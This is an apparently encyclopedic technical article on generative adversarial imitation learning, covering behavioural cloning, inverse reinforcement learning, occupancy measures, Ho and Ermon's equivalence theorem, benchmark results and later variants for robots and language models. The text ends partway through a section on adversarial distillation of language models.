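# Generative adversarial imitation learning: robustness to perturbation, Lipschitz regularisation and the comparison with reward recovery

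## Learning from demonstrations, with and without a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a method for training an agent, such as a simulated robot, to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert. It is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples instead of from hand-written rules or a score for good performance. GAIL trains two neural networks together. One chooses actions, and the other is a classifier that learns to distinguish the resulting behaviour from the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed the method as a way to learn how to act without first working out what the expert was trying to achieve.

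Imitation learning is useful because people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program. An early success was ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that copy the expert's behaviour directly and methods that infer the objective behind it. GAIL grew out of the attempt to infer objectives, but it produces a policy.

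### Basic terms

Suppose a car has to stay in the middle of its lane. The state s is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the car's distance from the centre line and its heading. The action a is the steering angle. The dynamics determine, perhaps with some randomness, which state follows from a given state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

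A reward r(s,a) is a number attached to each step, say 1 while the car is within half a metre of the centre and 0 otherwise. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Reinforcement learning searches, usually by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected return.

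The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the car is just inside the left edge of the half-metre band and drifting left. The reward at this step is 1 however the driver steers, but Q is higher for steering right because that keeps the car in the band at later steps.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. It contains no rewards, which makes imitation a separate problem from reinforcement learning.

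### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Any supervised learning method can then fit a policy to this data, without a reward or any further driving.

The clone's own actions determine which states it meets next, so a mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrations barely cover. A careful driver's recordings, for example, contain few examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. A clone that ends up there after a small mistake has little to go on and is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If the clone errs with probability ε on the expert's states, and the cost of each step is at most 1, then its total cost over T steps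 can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound is quadratic because there are T chances to err, and one error can raise the cost of every later step. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. In some problems, the extra cost does grow quadratically.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. The extra cost then grows roughly linearly in T, provided the expert could recover quickly from a single wrong action. DAgger cannot be used in Ho and Ermon's setting, because the learner cannot query the expert during training.

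How quickly errors compound with the length of the run depends on the assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtain linear growth from plain cloning when the expert is deterministic, the training loss is logarithmic and a single set of parameters serves every time step. If the total reward of a run also stays within a fixed range, their bound no longer depends on the length of the run. If each time step has a separate policy instead, the quadratic term returns.

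Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, at least in theory. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that analyses of the kind Foster and colleagues use require the clone to reproduce the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when the action is a choice among ten buttons but not when it is a steering angle. They construct control problems in which disturbances die out on their own and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error during execution that exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in the length of the run. In their argument, the demonstrations do not reveal which of two possible systems the learner is in, and a policy that imitates well enough for one destabilises the other.

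This is a worst case and may not describe typical tasks. Foster and colleagues trained clones on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and found no deterioration as runs grew longer. Simchowitz and colleagues identify ways to avoid it, including sufficiently varied expert data and policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same lower bound and changes how the data are collected and the actions executed, since a better learning procedure alone cannot help. The bound also covers methods that infer a reward, unless they let the learner practise in the environment, as GAIL does.

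### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations, usually to train a policy on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for recovering a reward instead of copying the demonstrated behaviour directly. A reward can carry over to new instances of a task where a copied policy might not. It also narrows the search to policies that make sense under some plausible objective. And because the learner practises in the environment during training, it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes before deployment.

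The difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. Less trivially, two rewards may agree on the road and disagree about the ditch, and an expert who never enters the ditch gives no evidence either way. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular way of settling on an answer. It models the expert as someone who pursues a high return but also gets a bonus for randomness, so that occasional errors do not rule out an otherwise good explanation. Write J(π, r) for the expected discounted return of policy π under reward r, and H(π) for the bonus. Ho and Ermon write the objective in terms of costs. With rewards in their place, it is:

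maximise over r: J(expert, r) − max over π of [ J(π, r) + H(π) ]

For each candidate reward, the method finds the best that any policy could do, counting the bonus, then chooses the reward under which the expert falls least short of that. The bonus H(π) is the causal entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) along a run. "Causal" means it measures only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent has seen so far. Entropy over whole trajectories would also count randomness in the dynamics, so maximising it would favour icy roads, where the car's path is harder to predict.

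Finding the inner maximum takes most of the computation. A classic algorithm starts with a guess at the reward and solves for the best policy under it. It then compares how much of each relevant feature, such as closeness to the kerb, the policy and the expert accumulate. If the policy spends more time near the kerb than the expert does, the algorithm slightly lowers the reward for being there. It then solves for the best policy again from scratch, even though the reward has barely changed. This is routine in a small world with known dynamics, but in a large or unknown one, every adjustment of the reward requires a full reinforcement learning run.

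Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, call this a strange inversion, because the harder problem is nested inside the easier one. Swamy and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the learner may need on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to get within half of the best achievable value, where |A| is the number of available actions and T is the number of steps. With two actions and 30 steps, that is about a billion interactions. They reduce this to a polynomial number per iteration by starting practice runs from states the expert visited, but in the worst case errors then compound quadratically again. Wu and Choudhury instead add the expert's recorded steps to the inner learner's memory and use the expert's actions when estimating Q. On four simulated robots, this reached 70% of expert performance between 2 and 18 times sooner than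 their baseline.

Ho and Ermon asked why one should learn a reward at all if the goal is to act like the expert and researchers mostly judge IRL by the resulting actions.

### Occupancy measures

Learning without a reward requires another way to compare behaviour over whole runs, and the occupancy measure ρ(s,a) provides one. It is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ.

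A smaller version of the lane has two states, centre and edge, and two actions, staying put and moving to the other state. Every run starts in the centre, and γ = 0.5. The expert always stays in the centre. When a learner is in the centre, it moves to the edge half the time, and when it is at the edge, it always moves back.

| State and action | Expert's ρ | Learner's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, stay | 2.0 | 0.8 |
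| Centre, move | 0 | 0.8 |
| Edge, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, move | 0 | 0.4 |

Both columns add up to 1/(1−γ) = 2, so halving the entries turns them into probabilities. The entries for each state must also add up to its starting probability plus half the total of the entries that lead into it. The learner starts in the centre and entries totalling 1.2 lead back there, so its total for the centre is 1 + 1.2/2 = 1.6.

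The expected return is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. If staying in the centre earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the expert's return is 2.0 and the learner's is 0.8. A policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert therefore earns the same return under every reward r(s,a), including the unknown one the expert had in mind. Dividing an entry by the total for its state also recovers the policy. In the centre, the learner stays with probability 0.8/1.6, or one half. The expert never visits the edge, so the same calculation there gives zero divided by zero, and the occupancy measure doesn't show what the expert would do in that state.

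### Generative adversarial networks

Comparing occupancy measures entry by entry is impossible with millions of states and a handful of demonstrations. GAIL instead adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, in which a generator turns random noise into samples and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a given sample came from the generator. (The original paper uses the opposite convention, with D as the probability that a sample is real.) The two are trained in turn, D to tell real samples from generated ones and the generator to make D err more often. For a fixed generator, the best possible D at any point is p_gen/(p_gen + p_real), the generator's share of the combined probability there. With this D, the generator's loss equals a constant plus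 twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the generated and real distributions. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and D is then one half everywhere. The proof assumes networks that can represent any function, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to real ones. In GAIL, the policy replaces the generator and state-action pairs replace images.

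### Lipschitz continuity

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how steep it can get. Formally, there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs, the outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a policy corrects its steering by 4 degrees for each metre the car is off-centre, up to one metre. Between 1.0 and 1.1 metres, the correction rises from 4 degrees to 24, and it stays there beyond that. The Lipschitz constant over the whole range is 200 degrees per metre because of that steep stretch. For any position less than half a metre from the centre, the local constant, measured within 0.2 metres of that position, is only 4 degrees per metre. A sensor error of 0.1 metres therefore changes the steering by at most 0.4 degrees near the centre, but by as much as 20 degrees further out.

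The 200 is a global Lipschitz constant and the 4 is a local one. In *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) call a function locally Lipschitz with radius r if L bounds its rate of change between every point and its neighbours within r, and globally Lipschitz if r is infinite. On a domain without gaps, the two conditions are the same, since any long path can be split into short ones. The local condition is weaker only when it applies at selected points. This is the case in their training method, which penalises steepness only around sampled states.

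### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In GAIL and GANs, "adversarial" describes a training game between two networks, whereas in computer security it describes an attack. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the security sense in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which catalogues attacks and defences. An attack on a policy typically changes what the policy observes so that it acts badly. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) used such attacks in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* to cut the average task success of cloned policies by at least 65%. To avoid confusion between the two senses, Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished their method from "adversarial examples", inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, when they introduced GANs.

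A policy that succeeds in the training game is not necessarily resistant to attack, because the discriminator scores only the states and actions that the policy produces when its observations are correct. As expected, Memarian and colleagues report that GAIL policies perform well when observations are accurate and poorly when they are noisy.

The steering example shows how this can happen even after perfect training. Suppose the expert stays within half a metre of the centre and steers 4 degrees per metre. One learner has the steep stretch beyond one metre, while another steers 4 degrees per metre at every distance. Started near the centre, both drive exactly like the expert, so they have the same occupancy measure and no discriminator can separate them. But if each receives a false reading of 1.1 metres, the first turns the wheel 24 degrees and the second 4.4.

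## How adversarial imitation replaces reward recovery with behaviour matching

Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces the same policy as solving a single problem, which is to keep the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's while acting as randomly as possible. GAIL approximately solves one version of that problem.

### The theorem

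Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They let the cost c(s,a) be any function of state and action, because a narrow family might not contain one that explains complicated behaviour. With so much freedom and only a few demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning can overfit. It could, for example, give a low cost to the exact steps in the recordings and a high cost to everything else. They therefore subtract a penalty ψ(c), the regulariser, which assigns one number to each whole cost function and has to be convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. The inverse step becomes:

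maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of [ −H(π) + E_π c ] − E_expert c

Here E_π c is the expected discounted total cost of policy π, and H(π) is its causal entropy. Reinforcement learning then takes the resulting cost and returns the policy that minimises −H(π) + E_π c. According to the theorem, the two steps together return the policy that solves:

minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

The symbols ρ_π and ρ_E stand for the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. Their difference is a table with a positive entry wherever the learner goes too often and a negative one wherever it goes too rarely. ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ, and it turns such a table x into a single number:

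ψ*(x) = max over c of [ Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c) ]

When x is ρ_π − ρ_E, the sum is the learner's expected total cost minus the expert's. So ψ* is the largest value, over all cost functions, of this difference minus the penalty ψ assigns to the cost function. If ψ penalises a cost function heavily, differences in behaviour that show up only under that function add little to ψ*. Choosing a regulariser for the costs therefore amounts to choosing a measure of distance between behaviours.

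### Why the two routes meet

The proof turns the problem into a game over one quantity:

L(ρ, c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a)

One player picks the learner's behaviour ρ to make L small, and the other picks the cost c to make it large. In inverse reinforcement learning the cost player moves first and has to allow for the behaviour player's best reply. In the theorem's formula the behaviour player moves first. The order makes no difference here because L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. It does matter in many other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where whoever reveals their choice first loses. Under the conditions here, the game has a saddle point, a pair (ρ, c) at which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

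Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost at the saddle point, and minimising the theorem's formula finds the behaviour at that same point. Running reinforcement learning on that cost must produce the same behaviour, because the entropy term makes L strictly convex in ρ, so there is only one minimum.

The argument relies on describing behaviour by its occupancy measure ρ, because expected cost is linear in ρ but not in the policy's action probabilities, which also affect later states. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a learner that can adopt any policy. Simulated robots have continuous states, and the problem is not convex in the weights of a neural network, so the theorem motivates the practical algorithm but does not guarantee its success.

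### The cost as a price

Suppose ψ is zero for every cost function. Any mismatch between ρ_π and ρ_E then makes ψ* infinite, because scaling up the cost function can make the difference in expected cost between the learner and the expert arbitrarily large. The learner therefore has to match the expert exactly, maximising entropy subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state and action.

Each constraint in a problem like this has a dual variable, also known as a Lagrange multiplier. Here the dual variable for the pair (s,a) is the cost c(s,a). It should rise if the learner visits the pair more often than the expert does, and fall if the learner visits it less often. At the right costs, the learner's lowest-cost behaviour, counting the entropy bonus, is the expert's behaviour. The classic algorithm adjusts costs in this way when it lowers the reward near the kerb because the policy spends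 too long there. Optimisation theory calls this procedure dual ascent, and it is efficient only when the best policy for a given set of costs is easy to find.

In a small example with one state, two actions A and B, and γ = 0.9, the occupancy measure sums to 10. The expert's occupancy is 8 for A and 2 for B. Under fixed costs, a learner with the entropy bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(−c), so it matches the expert by choosing A 80% of the time if B's cost is log 4, or about 1.39, higher than A's. Costs of 0 for A and 1.39 for B therefore produce the same policy as costs of 5 and 6.39.

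### What different regularisers give

A constant regulariser leads to exact matching, which Ho and Ermon consider impractical. With a few hundred recorded steps, almost every entry of the estimated ρ_E is zero, so the learner would have to avoid nearly every state-action pair merely because the recordings are short. Exact matching would also impose one constraint for each pair.

Even a perfect match does not determine the policy in states the expert never visits, such as the edge in the two-state lane. This does no harm for a single agent in an unchanged environment, but *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that it can be serious when several agents interact. In an example the paper adapts, the learned policies have exactly the experts' occupancy measure, yet one player could gain by deviating from its policy, and the gain grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). The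 demonstrations contain no information about how the other players should respond in the states this player can reach by deviating.

Another choice of ψ is an indicator, which is zero for cost functions inside a chosen set C and infinite for all others. This gives apprenticeship learning, an older approach, with an entropy bonus added:

minimise over π: −H(π) + max over c in C of [ E_π c − E_expert c ]

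The learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every cost in the set C. Classic versions build C from hand-chosen features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. If C contains every weighted sum of the features with squared weights adding up to at most 1, the largest excess of the learner's cost over the expert's is the Euclidean distance between their feature totals. If the weights must instead be non-negative and add up to 1, it is the learner's largest excess over the expert on any single feature.

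These methods compare only a few totals, so they can train large neural networks in environments with hundreds of observed quantities. However, the features may miss what matters. Suppose the only feature is the car's offset from the centre line, positive to the right and negative to the left. A car that weaves evenly from side to side has the same total as one that holds the centre, so no cost in the set can separate them. The theorem explains this failure in general terms. Apprenticeship learning has to encode the expert as a cost function in C, and C may not contain a suitable one.

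Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that was as manageable as the indicator but left the cost function free to take any shape. Their ψ_GA is infinite unless the cost is negative everywhere. Otherwise it is the expert's expected discounted total of g(c(s,a)), where:

g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ)

The function g is smallest, at about 1.39, when the cost is −0.69, and it grows without limit as the cost approaches its upper limit of zero. The penalty is therefore large for a cost function that assigns high costs to the expert's steps. Because the penalty is an average over the expert's data, it adapts to the demonstrations, whereas the set C is the same for every dataset.

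The connection with classifiers comes from a substitution. Write the cost as c = log D, where D lies between 0 and 1, and put it into the definition of the conjugate:

Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) log D − Σ ρ_E [ −log D − log(1 − D) ] = Σ ρ_π log D + Σ ρ_E log(1 − D)

The two terms in ρ_E log D cancel. What remains is the training objective of a discriminator that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner, so maximising over cost functions is the same as training the best possible discriminator. As in a GAN, the maximum equals a constant plus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which here are occupancy measures. GAIL's objective is therefore:

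minimise over π: D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

The weight λ sets how much the objective rewards randomness in the policy. When λ is zero, matching the expert exactly is optimal. A positive λ generally moves the optimum towards a policy somewhat more random than the expert's.

### The algorithm

GAIL starts with a randomly initialised policy and discriminator and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
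2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator's weights that raises D on the learner's pairs and lowers it on the expert's.
3. Give each recorded step the cost log D, estimate Q from the discounted costs of that step and those after it, and shift the policy towards actions with a low Q.

Adversarial imitation has to use the discriminator's output as a cost for reinforcement learning, because the policy's actions affect later states through unknown dynamics. An image generator doesn't need reinforcement learning, since the discriminator's gradient can pass back through the image to the generator's weights. Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update.

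The labels vary between implementations. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the original paper labels the learner's data 1, as here, while most modern code labels the expert's data 1.

In the example with two actions, suppose the learner starts by choosing A and B equally often, so that its occupancy is (5, 5) and the expert's is (8, 2). The best discriminator gives A a value of 5/(5+8) = 5/13 and B a value of 5/(5+2) = 5/7. The costs are the logarithms of these values, about −0.96 and −0.34. A has the lower cost, so the learner shifts towards it. The table shows how the best discriminator changes with the learner's behaviour.

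| Learner's occupancy (A, B) | D for A | D for B | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0.38 | 0.71 | −0.96 | −0.34 |
| (7, 3) | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.76 | −0.51 |
| (8, 2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| (10, 0) | 0.56 | 0 | −0.59 | −∞ |

The difference in cost shrinks as the learner approaches the expert. When the two match, D is one half for both actions, and no change in behaviour lowers the expected cost. The steps have to be short, as the last row shows, because a learner that optimised fully against the costs in the first row would choose A every time. The next discriminator would then make B infinitely attractive, and the learner would swing back towards B.

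The final costs, −0.69 for both actions, differ from the costs of 0 and 1.39 calculated earlier. A new learner trained from scratch with the entropy bonus will reach the expert's behaviour using the earlier costs, but the final costs give it no information about which action to prefer. This is one reason to doubt that the discriminator's score is a reward in the usual sense.

### The 2016 experiments

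Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used the MuJoCo physics simulator and ranged from Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves to a target, to a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. The experts were policies that they had trained with TRPO on each task's true cost. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with both kinds of apprenticeship learning, using the same network architecture for every policy. Some of their average scores with the smallest datasets were:

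| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. Cloning partly caught up as the number of demonstrations grew. With 25 demonstrations it scored 3,384 on Hopper, close to the expert, but on the humanoid it never passed 60% of expert performance, even with 240. Apprenticeship learning was erratic; feature matching, for example, equalled the expert on Hopper but did worse than random actions on Ant. On the three classic tasks, GAIL beat cloning at every dataset size, but feature matching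 often matched GAIL or did slightly better.

Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11, compared with −4 for the expert and −43 for a random policy. GAIL averaged −67, worse than random, and its scores varied greatly between runs. A small entropy bonus (λ = 0.001) raised the average to −32. With 18 demonstrations, cloning was still slightly ahead.

GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the simulator. Four demonstrations of about 50 steps each come to 200 expert steps, but training took 25 million simulator steps on Hopper or Ant and 75 million on the humanoid. That is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost, so GAIL removed the need to write down a reward without reducing the amount of trial and error. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning to speed up training.

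The comparison with cloning depends partly on how the data were prepared. The GAIL experiments kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which makes imitation harder. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full recordings. The demonstrations also came from artificial experts. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varied more than 50 design choices across over 500,000 trained agents and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, so an algorithm that does well on artificial demonstrations may do badly on human ones.

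### Other divergences

The appendix to the 2016 paper shows that the same construction, with other classification losses, leads to other f-divergences, which are measures built from the ratio q = ρ_E/ρ_π at each state-action pair. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, extended the framework to divergences that treat the two distributions differently. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions. Forward KL averages over what the expert does, so it penalises the learner for leaving out any of it, while reverse KL averages over what the learner does, so it penalises anything the expert wouldn't do.

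The choice of divergence matters when experts disagree. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that blends the two routes will hit the obstacle. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, found that both behaviour cloning and GAIL often blend behaviours this way. They argue for the reverse KL divergence because it lets a policy copy just one group of drivers.

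In practice, changing the divergence means changing the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward. The table applies three such formulas to the example above, with the learner at (5, 5), so q is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. AIRL is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL designed to recover a reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, the forward version, from it.

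| Method | Divergence | Reward | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + q), which equals −log D | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| AIRL | Reverse KL | log q | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | −q log q | −0.75 | 0.37 |

GAIL and AIRL both give the higher reward to A, the action that the learner underuses, while FAIRL gives it to B. FAIRL's expected total reward equals the negative forward KL divergence, up to a constant factor, but the rewards change with the policy. A policy step that treats them as fixed moves away from the expert in this example. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the formula as making the policy spread out first and then close in on the expert's behaviour from outside.

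FAIRL was built to find out why adversarial methods outperform cloning when data are scarce. Like FAIRL, cloning minimises a forward KL divergence, but it compares only the expert's and the learner's choices of action in states the expert visited. Other adversarial methods differ from cloning both in the divergence they use and in comparing the states themselves. In experiments on simulated robots, most of the advantage came from matching the states, which agrees with the account of compounding error.

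### Replayed data

GAIL needs a lot of practice data, in large part because it discards that data after each update. Kostrikov and colleagues kept all past steps in a replay buffer and trained both the policy and the discriminator on samples from it. This reduced the amount of practice needed by a factor of about ten on average.

The replay buffer also changed what the discriminator compares. The buffer mixes the learner's behaviour from all of training, whereas the theory requires the behaviour of the current policy. Weighting each old step by how likely the current policy is to produce it would correct this in principle, but these weights are hard to estimate. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the method still worked well. *TAD* (2026), which uses adversarial imitation to transfer the skills of one robot control model to another, takes a more cautious approach. It replays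 old data to the discriminator but updates the policy only on fresh experience.

### Imitation from states alone

Videos show what a person does but not the muscle commands behind it. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted GAIL to demonstrations that lack actions. In their method, GAIfO, the discriminator D(s,s′) receives a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. They proved a version of Ho and Ermon's theorem, without the entropy term, for the discounted frequency of these transitions. Unlike matching state-action frequencies, matching transitions doesn't identify the expert's policy, because several policies can produce the same transitions, for instance if two actions have the same effect. Torabi et al. accept this because the aim is to have the same effect on the world as the expert.

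On tasks with a few numerical state variables, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, even though only GAIL could see the expert's actions. In other experiments, the networks received several consecutive image frames, so that speeds were visible. The learner fell short of the expert, which had access to the exact state. But it did as well as an agent that learned from the same images with the true reward, so the shortfall may be due to the images rather than the imitation.

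The discriminator needs pairs of states because single states can fail to distinguish different behaviours. For example, a runner going clockwise round a track visits each place as often as one going anticlockwise. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state cooperative game in which the learned policies visit every state exactly as often as the experts do, but one player earns an average of −1 per step, compared with 2/3 under the experts' policies. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) nevertheless describes several later methods that match single states, including one that learns a model of the dynamics and uses it during adversarial training.

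### Current practice

The basic loop has changed little. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe it as running the policy, estimating the ratio q with a classifier, and converting the ratio into a reward. They replace TRPO with its simpler successor PPO and add a gradient penalty to steady the discriminator. Their own contribution concerns the conversion formula. They had a language model propose and recombine formulas, and tested 200 of them by training a policy with each on a small video game. With x = log q, the best was:

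r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1]

On that game, the new formula brought the learner's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did, and raised the score by 12.5%. It also beat the established formulas on two other games, and on average on a set of simulated robots, though AIRL had a slightly higher median there. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it works because it gives almost no reward for poor behaviour. At x = −2, which is typical of random actions, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.13, while the new one gives 0.002. The new formula does not correspond to any valid f-divergence, so the theory that led to GAIL does not cover it.

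In robotics, adversarial imitation now often supplies only part of the reward. *DAMP* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to walk using a weighted sum of a task reward and a style reward. The style reward comes from a discriminator that compares the robot's state transitions with reference motions. A drawback of this technique, known as adversarial motion priors, is that each new policy needs a new discriminator and access to the whole motion dataset. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, replace the discriminator with a generative model of human motion that they train once and then freeze. The model takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement, partly covered with noise, and reconstructs a more natural version. The closer the robot's movement is to that version, the more reward the policy earns. In tennis, a single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes when the model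 also received the target and timing of the shot, but not when trained with the task reward alone.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) also applies the method to language models. It trains one model to answer questions and another, the judge, to distinguish those answers from reference answers. The first model's only reward is the judge's estimate of whether its answer is a reference answer. The judge doesn't receive the reasoning that led to an answer, much as GAIfO's discriminator doesn't receive actions. On four-digit multiplication, the model trained this way reached 95% accuracy, compared with 94% for a model rewarded for each correct product. The judge's accuracy fell towards one half as the answers improved, as the theory predicts when a learner approaches its expert.

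Bou and colleagues also compared the method with supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, the language-model counterpart of cloning. Fine-tuning scored only 0.5% on multiplication. On a chemistry task, working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure, fine-tuning scored 94% and the adversarial method 82%.

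## How the discriminator's score differs from a recovered reward

GAIL trains its policy by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward at every step, and the discriminator supplies a surrogate reward. The policy receives −log D(s,a), which is large where its behaviour resembles the expert's. GAIL is commonly said to learn no reward, which is right only if "reward" means more than a training signal. A recovered reward is a fixed function that is still useful after training, so a new learner that starts from scratch and maximises it should end up behaving like the expert. The discriminator's score generally fails this test.

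### What the score measures

With the best possible discriminator for a given learner, the reward is:

−log D = log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π)

This formula depends on the learner's own behaviour. In the example with two actions, choosing A earns 0.96 if the learner picks both actions equally often but only 0.59 if it always picks A, although the expert is the same. The reward therefore changes during training, because every policy update changes the ratio that the discriminator is estimating.

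When the policy matches the expert perfectly, every step the expert might take earns a reward of 0.69, so the reward cannot be used to rank one action above another. Ho and Ermon call the discriminator a "local cost function", meaning that it shows how the current policy should change, and a policy that already matches the expert needs no change.

### Freezing the discriminator

Suppose someone freezes the discriminator at the end of a successful run and trains a new policy with its score as the reward. In the two-action example, every policy then has the same return, so a learner with an entropy bonus would choose A half the time, while the expert chooses it 80% of the time.

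Freezing the discriminator earlier works better. The table shows how often a new learner with an entropy bonus chooses A, for different behaviours of the original learner when the discriminator was frozen. The last column uses AIRL's reward, log(1−D) − log D, which equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

| Original learner's share of A | New learner's share, trained on −log D | New learner's share, trained on log(1−D) − log D |
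|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 70% | 56% | 63% |
| 80% (matches the expert) | 50% | 50% |

The better the original learner imitates the expert, the less a new learner can learn from the frozen discriminator. Without the entropy bonus, a new learner would always choose A in the first two rows and have no preference in the last.

Real discriminators are never exactly constant, but they are still unreliable. The optimal discriminator is undefined (zero divided by zero) in states that neither the expert nor the current learner visits, and the network's output there depends on whatever remains from earlier training. A new policy starts by acting more or less at random, so it will spend much of its time in such states.

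### Frozen and moving discriminators in language models

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on language models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary model that returns text but not the probabilities behind it. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the small model is the student and GPT-5-Chat is the teacher. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, and the score it gives the student's answer is the student's reward. The student samples eight answers to each prompt and shifts towards those that score above the group's average. When GPT-4o graded answers to held-out chat prompts, the largest student scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and 51.7 for the teacher.

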